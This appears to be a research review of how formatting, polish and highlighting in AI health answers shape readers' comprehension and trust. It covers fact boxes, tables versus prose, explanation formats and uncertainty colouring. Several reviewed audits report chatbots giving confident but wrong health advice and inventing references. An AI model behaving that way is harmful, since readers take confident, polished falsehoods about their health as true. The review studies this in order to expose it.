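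None of this proves that style misleads voters, since a longer answer may be more complete and a good writer may use bold text to mark what matters. If style were only a distraction, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability that don't depend on votes. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted their ranking for formatting, its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests, went from 0.717 to 0.703, a difference well within the range of chance. They concluded that only an experiment that varies presentation while keeping the content fixed could distinguish bias from quality. The bold-removal test by Zhang and colleagues did this, but it used machines as judges.

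### Readers who preferred AI fact-checks

In a smaller study, *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) examined why people like LLM-written health text. They collected 1,498 articles in which professional fact-checkers addressed false claims about COVID-19, and had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral write articles about the same claims. Then 99 US adults each compared five pairs of articles, without knowing that AI had written any of them.

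Readers judged the LLM article clearer in 62.2% of the 495 comparisons, more complete in 62.0% and more persuasive in 61.8%. They said the LLM articles started with the main point, left out unnecessary detail, and sounded calm and professional. They also liked the references to reputable organizations, although the researchers note that LLMs cite such sources even when the citations are wrong or invented.

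By automated measures of the full collection, however, the LLM articles used less evidence, expressed less certainty and required a higher level of education to read. Readers still found them clearer, perhaps because clarity depends more on organization than on the sentence and word lengths that readability formulas count. The lower certainty also suggests that an answer can seem authoritative without sounding especially certain.

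The safest conclusion from the study is that LLMs are good at the kind of presentation people like. It doesn't show that readers prefer polish to accuracy, because it never compared their reactions to correct and incorrect LLM articles, and most of the LLMs' verdicts on the claims were right. To match lengths, the researchers also used only human articles of 250 to 350 words, when the average was 765, so the comparison excluded the professionals' longer work.

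### Has polish lost its value as a clue?

Many researchers worry that readers still treat a polished answer as a sign of care when it no longer is one. The argument goes like this:

1. Before chatbots, it took effort or money to make a health answer fluent, well organized and well referenced.
2. People and institutions that made this effort were more likely than others to check their facts, so polished answers were right more often.
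3. A chatbot polishes all its answers at no extra cost, including the wrong ones.
4. The polish of a chatbot's answer therefore tells readers nothing about whether that answer is right.

The economist Michael Spence described the general principle in 1973, using education as his example. Employers can infer from a degree that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people need more effort to earn it. If everyone could get a degree without effort, employers couldn't use it to judge ability.

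Readers can't use polish to judge accuracy when right and wrong answers are equally likely to be polished. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of accurate health pages used to look polished, compared with 20% of inaccurate ones. A reader who thought a page had a 50% chance of being right could raise that estimate to 75% on seeing that it was polished, because polish was three times as common among accurate pages. If a chatbot polishes 98% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones, the estimate should stay at 50%.

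The second premise is the weakest. Sellers of quack remedies could always pay for a handsome website, so polish may never have been a very good guide to accuracy. If so, readers have lost less than the argument implies. The conclusion about chatbots depends on the third premise, which applies only to answers from the same chatbot. Polish might still help a reader choose between a chatbot and an anonymous forum post, or between a strong model and a weak one, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to believe a particular answer from a chatbot.

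Chatbots have become much more accurate, and that record may be a reason to trust them more. It would be just as good a reason if their answers were in plain text, and polish still doesn't help readers find the answers that are wrong.

A chatbot's accuracy may also vary by topic. A chatbot that is reliable about vaccines but unreliable about diets may write about both in the same confident style.

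### How often are the answers wrong?

An audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues in *BMJ Open* found that the quality of chatbots' health answers varied by topic. According to Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, they put 50 questions to each of five chatbots, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, but they wrote confidently throughout, refused to answer only twice, and used language at about the level of a college student. This supports the third premise for tone, although the audit didn't measure layout.

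The 49.6% figure is a poor guide to how often a chatbot is wrong today. Tiller and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2, in versions dating from November 2022 to December 2024. They also chose subjects where misinformation is common and designed the questions to push chatbots towards bad advice. Some of the questions, such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?", contain an assumption that a good answer would have to challenge. People do ask such questions, but they also ask many easier ones.

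Other audits give lower figures, though not reassuring ones. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues that tested four chatbots on the kind of questions patients ask when seeking medical advice. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe ones from 5% to 13%. The study's questions differed from Tiller's, so the gap between their figures doesn't show whether chatbots improved. The twofold difference between chatbots matters because a reader who uses only one has nothing to compare its answers with.

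The rosacea researchers tested newer models and found that ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 always supplied references but invented some of them. Reading level has apparently been slow to improve too. *The readability and quality paradox* cites a test in which four chatbots, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, answered questions that parents might ask about children's health, and all four wrote above the recommended reading level.

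Published audits lag well behind the technology. The models from the GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 families that Arena added to its leaderboards in September 2026 are generations ahead of anything in Tiller's audit, and their error rates on ordinary health questions are probably a good deal lower. But the argument about polish holds as long as some wrong answers look like the right ones.

### Polished answers in ordinary searches

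People see these answers even if they never open a chatbot, because Google often shows an AI Overview, a summary written by AI, above its search results. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 real search queries in each of seven countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and India, between 8 October and 8 November 2024. Of these queries, 808 were about health and did not mention COVID-19. Searches using those 808 queries returned an AI Overview 51% of the time, compared with 1% for searches that mentioned COVID-19.

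The share has grown since. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that AI answered 58% of health queries worldwide in 2025, by which time the feature had reached 229 countries and territories. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) cites 64.7% for early 2026, but for searches on any topic that are phrased as questions. Li and Aral found that Google was about three times as likely to show an AI Overview for a question as for a statement, so the 64.7% figure doesn't by itself show a further rise for health.

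A page of search results shows several sources side by side, and some of them may look careless or commercial. An AI Overview can combine material from a hospital, a supplement shop and a forum into two or three paragraphs in a uniform style, which removes the differences in presentation that could help a searcher judge the sources.

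## Do tables, lists and diagrams help readers, and do they raise trust?

A table can help people understand a chatbot's answer, though neatness may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Researchers tested tables of health information long before chatbots existed, mostly to find better ways to explain a drug's benefits and possible harms to patients. In those trials, tables often improved comprehension. There is less evidence that they raise trust. In the largest trial, a table left trust unchanged, and in a recent experiment, doctors trusted tables the least of four formats.

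### Drug facts boxes

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and H. Gilbert Welch, three doctors at Dartmouth in the United States, designed the drug facts box, a one-page table that resembles the nutrition label on packaged food. Each row covers one outcome, such as a heart attack or nausea, and the columns show the percentage of people who had it with and without the drug.

Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, show what was wrong with the alternatives to the box, using Abilify, an antipsychotic also prescribed as an add-on for depression. The official patient guide listed an "inner sense of restlessness/need to move" among the common side effects, between dizziness and anxiety. This symptom, called akathisia, can be severe. In the trials, 25% of patients on Abilify had it, compared with 4% on a placebo. Readers couldn't have guessed this from the list, because it gave no numbers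 and made every side effect look equally important.

The placebo column also matters because people who take a dummy pill get headaches too, so a list of symptoms alone doesn't show which ones the drug causes. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review that Woloshin co-wrote, also argues for putting benefits and harms side by side. Its example is the box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In the two main trials combined, the drug had no meaningful advantage over a placebo on memory, reasoning or functioning, and the box shows that result on the same page as the figures for brain swelling and bleeding.

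In an early test, Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2007), in a paper also called *The Drug Facts Box*, gave 274 people, without instructions, a table about tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. On average they answered four of five questions correctly. 89% found the percentage of women on tamoxifen who got a blood clot, and 71% correctly answered a question that required subtracting one number from another. The test had no comparison group, and many participants had attended a medical school's public lectures, so they were probably more interested than most patients.

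The team then ran two national randomized trials, which Wiencke describes in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*. People saw advertisements for pairs of drugs with invented names but real data, with either facts boxes or the usual small print. In the heartburn trial, 70% of those with boxes correctly said that one drug was "a lot more effective" than the other, compared with 8% of those without. According to Schwartz and Woloshin, 68% with boxes and 31% without chose the better drug. In the other trial, 72% with boxes and 9% without correctly identified how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack. Of those without boxes, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

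These differences are very large, but the groups didn't have the same facts. Only 13% of the drug advertisements the Dartmouth team examined in popular magazines gave any data on benefit, so people without a box were mostly guessing. The trials are strong evidence that ordinary people can use numbers when they get them, but they provide only weak evidence that a table is better than a paragraph with the same numbers.

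A later trial with 2,944 people suggests that readers need some explanation even with a good table. When the table came with a short explanation that new drugs have a shorter safety record, 53% chose an older drug over an equally effective new one, compared with 34% without the explanation.

### The same facts in a table and in prose

*Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020) reports an experiment with 2,305 UK adults that varied only the layout of the information. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Participants read about antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccines for older people. Half saw a fact box, a table much like Schwartz and Woloshin's, and half saw the same information in prose. All participants then answered 12 questions with the information still on the screen.

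| | Fact box | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions right | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Questions right from memory, about six weeks later | 29.8% | 27.7% |
| Trust in the information (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.59 |
| Feeling informed (1 to 7) | 5.51 | 5.43 |
| How engaging the message was (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 3.45 |
| Would recommend the treatment to a relative | 63.4% | 61.3% |

The table improved comprehension by about ten percentage points, or roughly one more correct answer out of 12. People at every level of education benefited, and those who were worst with numbers may have benefited most. Little of the gain lasted in memory, but when participants saw the same material again after six weeks, comprehension was still 12 points higher with the table.

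Readers found the table more engaging and understood it better, but their trust hardly differed. Brick and colleagues measured trust by asking how reliable and how trustworthy the information was, and with samples this large, a rise of even 0.05 points is unlikely. This counts against the idea that easy reading raises trust, and it agrees with the large replications in which simple charts did not make a drug more convincing.

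However, everything in the fact boxes was true, so the trial shows only that formatting has close to zero effect on trust in correct answers (b₂ + b₃ in the earlier equation). Tables might have no effect on trust in any answer. They might also make errors more believable (a positive b₂), while in correct answers something else, such as readers seeing clearly how small a benefit is, offsets the increase in trust.

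The survey company accidentally left out the sources that Brick and colleagues had meant to include in both versions, and which might have raised trust. Of the people who wrote comments, 3.2% complained about this, some saying they couldn't judge the information without knowing where it came from. Some misunderstandings also evidently remained despite better comprehension scores, as 7.9% of commenters misread "out of 100" as the number of people in the study and thought the study was too small.

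Smaller experiments make the advantage of tables look less certain. In *Understanding the Harms and Benefits of Cancer Screening*, Petrova, Garcia-Retamero and Cokely (2015) gave 256 men information about prostate screening and 355 women information about breast screening, as text, a fact box or a visual aid. The visual aid was an icon array, a grid of small figures, some coloured to show how many people die or have treatment they didn't need. Visual aids generally worked best, improving comprehension by up to 18%.

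The fact box seems to have done no better than text. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, a systematic review, appears to report results from the same two experiments. Men answered 61% of questions correctly with the table and 64% with text, and women answered 60% and 61%. Only one comparison in the review favoured a table, by 85% to 72%. It was about antibiotics for ear infections and may well come from Brick's trial. So the case for tables over prose with identical content depends heavily on one trial, although a very good one.

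Icon arrays don't reliably improve comprehension over plain tables either. *Effect of Tabular and Icon Fact Box Formats on Comprehension* (McDowell, Gigerenzer and colleagues, 2019) compared a plain table with two versions that had icon arrays. In a laboratory study of 120 men, participants averaged 5.8 correct answers out of 8 while viewing the material and 5.4 from memory a few minutes later. Scores did not differ significantly between formats. A second study, of 244 men, also tested the information that a cancer organization already gave to the public. All the fact boxes improved knowledge in the short term, but the gain in recall had disappeared after six months.

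Aubertin, Frese and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension*, also found almost identical scores whether a fact box used percentages, frequencies such as "5 in 100", or bar charts. This was a pilot study of 227 mostly well-educated people, and many left questions blank, so it could have missed a modest difference. The researchers also noted that fact boxes had received little testing.

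### Questions that suit a table

These results may be mixed because the value of a table depends on the question the reader is trying to answer. In 1987 Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon pointed out that two displays can contain the same information but take different amounts of work to use. A paragraph and a table may both give the risk of stomach bleeding with ibuprofen, but in the table a reader can go straight to that figure and find the one for the other drug in the next cell.

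A table therefore works best when someone is comparing a few options on the same attributes. For example, a reader who wants to know which painkiller is safer for a person with an ulcer can look along one row. In prose, the reader has to find the sentence about one drug, remember it, and find the matching sentence about the other. A table removes most of this extraneous load.

Several of Brick's questions were of this sort. One was how many of 100 children with an ear infection had a ruptured eardrum after taking antibiotics, and the answer, 1, was in a single table cell. The trial may therefore show mainly that tables help people find information, which is still very useful to a patient.

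The advantage seems larger when the alternative is a long document. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, a review of research on the committees that write clinical guidelines, describes a small trial in which some readers of a systematic review also got a summary table. On one question about risk, 93% of those with the table answered correctly, compared with 44% of those without it. On another, the figures were 87% and 11%.

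A table is much less suitable when each step depends on the one before. Suppose someone took a cold remedy at noon and wants to know whether they can take acetaminophen now. They need to know whether the remedy contains acetaminophen and, if it does, how much, how long to wait, and how much they have already had that day. A table could hold all these facts, but it wouldn't show which to consider first or when to stop. A numbered list, a branching diagram, or a short paragraph with words like "if" and "because" can show both.

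Chatbots often use bullet points for reasoning in which one point depends on another, and bullets tend to leave out connecting words such as "if". "Contains acetaminophen" and "wait four hours" may both be correct as separate bullets, but the reader has to work out that the second applies only if the first is true.

The systematic review of prognostic information found that people generally understood displays better when they contained less information. In one study, people did better with icon arrays for two treatments than for four. A chatbot can easily add another column to a table, and every column gives the reader more to compare.

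There is some evidence that headings help readers. *Know Your Audience* (2024), a study of plain-language summaries, cites an experiment by Santesso and colleagues in which structured headings and a narrative flow improved comprehension compared with paragraphs of results. It also cites interviews by Ellen and colleagues in which people said they preferred headings and bullets to paragraphs. The interviews are weaker evidence because readers may not understand a format better just because they prefer it.

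### Four ways to explain a diagnosis

None of these trials varied whether the information was correct. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* by varying both the format of an AI system's explanations and how often the system was wrong. Twenty-two general practitioners, aged 27 to 39, diagnosed simulated patients with shadows on the lung and had to distinguish diseases that can look alike, such as early lung cancer, tuberculosis and inflammation.

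In each trial a doctor had up to 90 seconds to study the patient's history, test results and scans. The AI system then proposed a diagnosis, and the doctor opened an explanation of how it had reached it and chose one of three diagnoses. The explanation came in one of four formats:

- a decision tree, which branches at each criterion and narrows down the possible diseases
- a flowchart, which links findings and causes in a larger network
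- a table of the relevant features
- the case in continuous text, with the key evidence highlighted

Each doctor used every format with both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the AI, in eight blocks of five patients (40 trials). After each block, the doctors rated their cognitive load on the NASA-TLX and their trust in the AI on a five-point scale.

| Explanation | Cognitive load | Seconds per case | Trust (of 5) | Correct diagnoses |
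|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.87 | 93.0 | 4.05 | 97.3% |
| Table | 7.34 | 88.2 | 3.02 | 96.8% |
| Highlighted text | 7.92 | 91.7 | 4.17 | 96.4% |
| Flowchart | 8.35 | 105.7 | 3.53 | 95.5% |

(The load scores are evidently not on the usual scale of 0 to 100, so only the differences between them mean much.)

Chu and colleagues had expected decision trees to earn the most trust and highlighted text the least. Instead, highlighted text earned the most trust, although it had the second-highest load. Tables earned the least, although they had the second-lowest load. Ease of reading alone therefore doesn't explain the differences in trust.

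The doctors' comments suggest another explanation. Eight of the 22 preferred highlighted text, partly because it was familiar from existing chatbots and kept the whole case in view. Five preferred decision trees, three tables and two flowcharts, and four couldn't choose. The few who liked tables found them good for comparing features quickly. But a diagnosis is a chain of reasoning, and as Chu and colleagues point out, a table doesn't show how one step leads to the next, so the doctor has to reconstruct the argument. A doctor who can't see how the AI got from the findings to the disease has a good reason to trust it less. Lay readers comparing the benefits and harms of a vaccine, as in Brick's trial, don't have to reconstruct a chain of reasoning.

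Highlighted text was also the only format in continuous prose, and no version left out the highlighting, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the highlighting from that of the prose. The 0.12-point gap between highlighted text and decision trees is too small to take seriously. Chu and colleagues report it as significant, which is surprising for 22 people whose ratings of each format varied by around a point.

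The format made no significant difference to accuracy, but the test was weak. Out of 220 diagnoses with each format, the doctors got 214 right with decision trees, 213 with tables, 212 with highlighted text and 210 with flowcharts. Because they were right more than 95% of the time with every format, even a useful explanation could improve accuracy very little. Chu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that harder cases might show a difference.

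### Did any format make trust follow accuracy?

The doctors' trust averaged 4.66 with the more reliable version of the AI and 2.72 with the less reliable one. If a format had improved trust calibration, this gap would have been wider with that format than with the others. Chu and colleagues tested whether the gap differed between formats and found no sign that it did (interaction F = 0.534). Highlighted text was associated with higher trust overall, but there was no evidence that it helped doctors distinguish the more reliable AI from the less reliable one.

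Trust differed by 1.15 points between highlighted text and tables, more than half the size of the effect of reliability. The difference in layout had no detectable effect on accuracy.

Still, Chu and colleagues planned their sample to detect a medium-sized effect. With only 22 doctors, they could easily have missed a small improvement in how closely trust matched reliability under one of the formats.

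The doctors also rated their trust once for every five patients. Their ratings show whether they noticed that one version of the AI was worse, but not whether they knew which of its suggestions to reject. A doctor who spotted two errors might have given a low rating to all five suggestions, including the three correct ones. The paper also doesn't report how often the less reliable AI was wrong, so readers can't judge how hard the difference was to notice.

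One published figure also seems inconsistent with the paper's description of its measures as close to normally distributed. If the ratings ran from 1 to 5, a mean of 4.66 with a standard deviation of 1.10 is possible only if nearly everyone gave the top score and a few gave the bottom one. The trust results need to be replicated before anyone designs a medical product around them.

The times may be more informative, because the effect of the AI's reliability on them did depend on the format. Doctors were fastest with decision trees when the AI was reliable, at 79 seconds per case, but took 107 seconds with them when it was unreliable. That increase of 28 seconds compares with 14 for flowcharts, 9 for highlighted text and 6 for tables.

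Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors spent the extra time checking. If so, a decision tree may encourage closer checking when the AI seems doubtful, since each branch is a separate claim that a doctor can test against the case. But the doctors may have been confused by a tree whose branches led to the wrong disease. Accuracy was so high that the extra seconds brought no visible benefit. Either way, the decision tree gave the clearest sign that doctors' effort varied with the AI's reliability, and a questionnaire on trust would not have shown this.

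Patients could well behave differently from these doctors, who could compare the AI's reasoning with a case they had just studied and were right in 95.5% of cases even with the unreliable version. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash usually hasn't studied the condition and can't tell which branch of a tree is wrong. The explanations were also for a diagnosis the AI had already made, whereas most consumer answers mix facts, advice and warnings.

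### Layout, length and reading level in AI answers

The next step would be to give laypeople the same AI health answer as a paragraph, a list or a table, include errors in some answers, and measure both comprehension and trust. Such trials are hard to find. Recent experiments on AI-written text have mostly changed the wording or reading level, and few measured trust.

The largest study comes from Google. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) used the company's Gemini models to rewrite 31 difficult passages in simpler language while losing as little information as possible. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the originals, the simplified versions or both, and asked two multiple-choice questions about each passage. People answered 44.3% of the questions correctly with the originals and 48.2%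 with the simplified text.

The gain was much larger for biomedical articles, at 14.6 percentage points, and generally larger for the questions people found hardest. Overall, it was about the same whether or not readers could still see the passage, so simpler wording did more than help them find the answer on the screen. Readers also rated the task as easier with the simpler wording, by 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

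Readers also became more confident, and this rise was significant in more subject areas than the rise in correct answers, so in some subjects people felt surer without clearly doing better. Guidroz and colleagues tested how well readers understood the passages, regardless of whether the passages were true, and didn't ask whether readers believed them. Easy wording tends to make health claims more credible, so simplifying a false claim might make it easier to believe as well as to understand. The passages were kept short because long texts in a pilot study had turned the task into a search for information, where headings and tables might have helped.

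*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries personalized to the reader. Fifty laypeople read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot questions before it wrote them a personalized summary. They averaged 9.03 out of 12 on comprehension with the experts' summaries and 9.83 with the personalized ones. Personalization may not fully explain the difference, because the summaries also differed in length and style, asking questions may have helped people learn, and everyone read the experts' summaries first.

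Readers rated the personalized summaries higher on all nine qualities in the questionnaire, including clarity of explanation and apparent faithfulness to the research. But these ratings had almost no correlation with how well readers understood the summaries (all coefficients were 0.08 or below). Chan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which readers rated AI-written and human-written summaries about equally but understood the human-written ones better. A company that chooses its layout by asking users which answer seems clearer could therefore choose one that users understand less well.

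Adapting an answer to the reader can also make it less accurate. Chan and colleagues had several models write summaries with and without information about the reader, and checked the added explanations against abstracts of medical papers. The share of claims in GPT-5.2's explanations that the abstracts supported fell from 64% to 51% when the model had a structured profile of the reader. A claim can be true without support in a handful of abstracts, but readers couldn't easily tell which claims were false.

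Findings on length are mixed. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported that people had more confidence in an LLM's answers to multiple-choice questions when its explanations were longer, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. But in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with about 400 people, neither the length nor the readability of a chatbot's answers predicted how much it persuaded them. This is a weak test, because one of the experimental conditions made answers only 21 words longer, and length and readability both varied with what the researchers were deliberately changing.

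Eye-tracking could show whether readers of a table examine the cells or just glance at the headings, but so far researchers have mostly used it for other purposes. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) reviews studies of AI-written news, which generally found a higher cognitive load for AI text than for human text. In one study, readers' eyes also rested on the AI text for longer. *Is easy-to-read easy for everyone?* tracked the eyes of adults of different ages as they read ordinary texts in an accessible layout, but it changed the spacing, alignment, contrast and pictures together, so it can't show which changes mattered.

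People sometimes say that the form of an answer persuaded them. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), an interview-based study of web search and chat, some participants accepted a chatbot's answer because it was in the right format and sounded plausible. One participant, who had got the task wrong, praised the chatbot's "concise, insightful answers" and called them more reliable than search results. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners made charts with ChatGPT, and eight of them said they trusted the charts because they looked clear. The charts averaged 2.4 design flaws each, and participants rarely checked the charts, even when they had said that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

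## Does highlighting help readers notice errors?

If people rarely check an answer that looks clear, marking the parts worth checking might help. Chatbots already use emphasis highlighting, mostly bold, which marks text as important whether or not it is correct. A chatbot that bolds "liver damage" in the painkiller table would also bold it if it had put those words in ibuprofen's column by mistake. Uncertainty highlighting marks text by how confident the system is that it is correct, for example with a red background behind a doubtful dose.

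Bold text usually doesn't help readers judge accuracy because, like polish, it is equally common on right and wrong statements. A red background can help if it appears more often on wrong statements. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's statements are wrong, and red covers 60% of the wrong statements and 10% of the right ones. A red statement then has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with less than 5% for an unmarked one.

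Bold text could still help indirectly by drawing attention to passages worth checking, but only if readers have something to check them against.

### Bold text in hospital instructions

Ahmed and colleagues showed participants the hospital's original discharge instructions next to GPT-4o's version, so readers could check any bold text against the original. They ran the experiment with 338 students on a business course, then with 563 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In the second run, the incorrect versions had errors in six places instead of three, and the highlighted ones had all six in bold. Key passages in the correct versions could also be bold, so the highlighting directed readers to certain passages without indicating whether they contained errors.

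| Effect on trust, on a scale of 1 to 5 (95% confidence interval) | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct version instead of incorrect | 2.107 (1.337 to 2.878) | 0.203 (0.115 to 0.290) |
| No bold instead of bold | 0.149 (−0.622 to 0.920) | 0.013 (−0.074 to 0.101) |
| One more point of dependency on AI | 0.277 (0.033 to 0.521) | 0.822 (0.715 to 0.929) |
| Change in the correct-incorrect gap per point of dependency | −0.399 (−0.695 to −0.104) | −0.459 (−0.577 to −0.340) |

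Bold text did not significantly change trust in either group. The evidence is stronger for the online workers, whose interval makes an average effect of much more than a tenth of a point unlikely. The students' interval is too wide to rule out a large effect.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that bold didn't improve calibration either, but the evidence for this is weaker because their published regression leaves out the interaction between bold and correctness (b₃ in the earlier equation), which would test it most directly. The regression does include a three-way interaction, which tests whether bold changed how dependency affects sensitivity, and this was not significant in either experiment. Average trust in each of the four groups would have been more informative.

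Even so, this result is discouraging for the use of bold. If pointing out errors helps anywhere, it should have helped here, because the original text was on the screen and, in the second experiment, every error was in bold.

Some highlighting may make readers worse at noticing errors. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which an LLM colours the facts in its answer to match the same facts in the question. Sixty-three students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading problems were right, with a two-minute limit for each answer. Students who saw the colours took 47 seconds on average, compared with 62 without colours. They accepted more of the right answers (84% compared with 79%), but also more of the wrong ones (45% compared with 28%). The gap between these two rates, which measures sensitivity to accuracy, was therefore 39 percentage points with colours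 and 51 without.

The colours showed which facts the LLM had used, and students may have taken this as a sign that it had used them properly. On these figures, the colours would still lead to more correct decisions overall if more than about 75% of the answers were right, though people would accept more of the wrong answers. Each group had only about 30 students, their scores varied a lot, and none of the problems were about health. The study is still a useful warning about helpful-looking colours, especially as doctors in Chu and colleagues' experiment gave highlighted text their highest trust ratings.

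### Readers who habitually rely on AI

Ahmed and colleagues were mainly interested in *learned dependency*, the habit of relying on AI that develops through repeated use. They measured it by asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with statements about their use of AI. The students rated six statements and the online workers rated 17.

In both groups, more dependent people trusted the AI versions more and distinguished less between correct and incorrect ones. For the online workers, the regression gives:

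trust in correct text − trust in incorrect text = 0.203 − 0.459 × (points above average dependency)

A reader of average dependency trusts the correct version 0.20 points more than the incorrect one. For a reader one point below average, the gap is 0.66 points. A reader one point above average trusts the incorrect version more, by 0.26 points. Trust in both versions rises with dependency, but by about 0.82 points per point of dependency for incorrect text and 0.36 for correct text.

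A reversal this large is hard to believe. Heavy AI users might well miss the errors, but that would only bring the gap to zero, and they have no obvious reason to prefer instructions with six mistakes. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the reversal, since the margin of error around −0.26 is only about 0.15 if the two estimates are independent. It more likely comes from the regression's use of a straight line. If the real gap shrinks quickly and then levels off near zero, a straight line fitted to it can fall below zero. The line crosses zero only 0.44 points above average, which, judging by the published intervals, would put roughly a quarter of the participants in the reversed range. Average trust among people of low, medium and high dependency would show whether the reversal is in the data or only in the fitted line.

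The second experiment's questionnaire is also a problem. It measured trust as the average of four ratings: one of the accuracy of the AI's output, one of its readiness for work with public health data, and two of AI tools in general. Only the first is about the text on the screen. Someone who likes AI can give high ratings on the other three after reading any version, which may explain why the gap was so small even though the texts had twice as many errors.

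The students' gap of 2.107 is ten times as large, but the two figures probably don't measure the same thing. The paper reports *centring* the dependency scale in both experiments, which means subtracting the average score so that zero stands for an average reader. The interval around the students' gap, 0.77 either side, is far too wide for a simple comparison between two halves of a group of 338, which suggests that this step was missed. If the scale still ran from 1 to 5, then 2.107 is the gap for a reader with a score of zero, which the scale doesn't allow. The gap would be 0.91 for a student who scored 3 and 0.11 for one who scored 5. Dependency would then weaken students' sensitivity to errors without reversing it, which is much more plausible.

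There are other reasons for caution:

- Ahmed and colleagues didn't check whether participants had noticed the errors, because asking might have influenced the trust ratings. A reader who saw a mistake and forgave it looks the same in the data as one who missed it.
- The students' answers on trust and dependency overlapped so much (a correlation of about 0.70) that the two questionnaires may have measured nearly the same attitude. The longer questionnaires in the second experiment passed this test.
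- The online workers earned $0.50 each. They were 78% male and 97% had a degree, so they don't resemble the general public, and some may have paid little attention. Few gave the same response to every statement, though.
- Nobody can assign a habit at random. People who depend heavily on AI may also know less about medicine.

The smaller gap among dependent readers appeared in two very different groups, so it deserves to be taken seriously as an association.

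### Colours that mark doubtful numbers

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with uncertainty highlighting, though in a test about cars. Participants chose between two SUVs for a delivery business, looking for the one with more cargo space relative to its length. In the first experiment, with 90 online workers, the last pair included a Toyota 4Runner, whose cargo space the LLM tended to get wrong. On that pair, 93% of people using an ordinary search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the LLM, yet the two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

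In the second experiment, 120 people made three such choices with an LLM-based search tool. One group saw plain answers. Another saw measurements highlighted in red where the LLM's confidence was low, and a third also saw them highlighted in green where it was high. On the first two choices, the tool was mostly right and all three groups did well. On the third choice, the tool's first answer was often wrong, and the two groups with highlighting saw the doubtful numbers in red.

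| | No colours | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the third choice | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Rated reliability of results (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The colours worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Most participants without colours decided after a single query. Among those with colours whose first query asked for the whole comparison at once, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the second choice, when the answer was right, compared with 15 of 31 on the third. People therefore checked more when they had more reason to, though this took some extra time. Reliability ratings did not differ significantly between groups, so measuring only trust would have missed the benefit.

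Two features of the experiment made the colours more likely to help. Spatharioti and colleagues set up the tool so that low confidence and errors coincided on the third choice, so they tested how people respond to a good signal, not how often an LLM provides one. They also gave the LLM the correct measurements for every query except the first one on that choice, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer. A patient who asks a chatbot the same question twice may get the same mistake both times. Even with these advantages, more than 40% of the people who saw the colours chose wrongly.

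### Where the colours come from

As an LLM writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Spatharioti and colleagues coloured the background of each number according to the probability of the token the LLM had chosen for it, using red for 50% or less and green for anything higher. They found schemes with more colours less effective in pilot tests.

To colour ordinary words, the probabilities of their parts have to be combined. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, averaged the logarithms of these probabilities and converted the result into a score:

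uncertainty of a word = 1 − e^(average log-probability of its tokens)

If an LLM writes "acetaminophen" as three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average log-probability is about −0.34 and the word's uncertainty score is 0.29. Words with higher uncertainty scores get a darker red background.

These scores measure how likely the LLM was to choose those words, not how likely the statement is to be true. An LLM can say that too much acetaminophen "damages", "harms" or "injures" the liver. If it divides the probability among the three verbs, the one it writes may turn red even though the sentence is correct. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, found the same problem in computer code. In their example, highlighting based on low probability marked a function's name, which could have been many other names, but missed the actual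 error, a "1" that should have been "−1".

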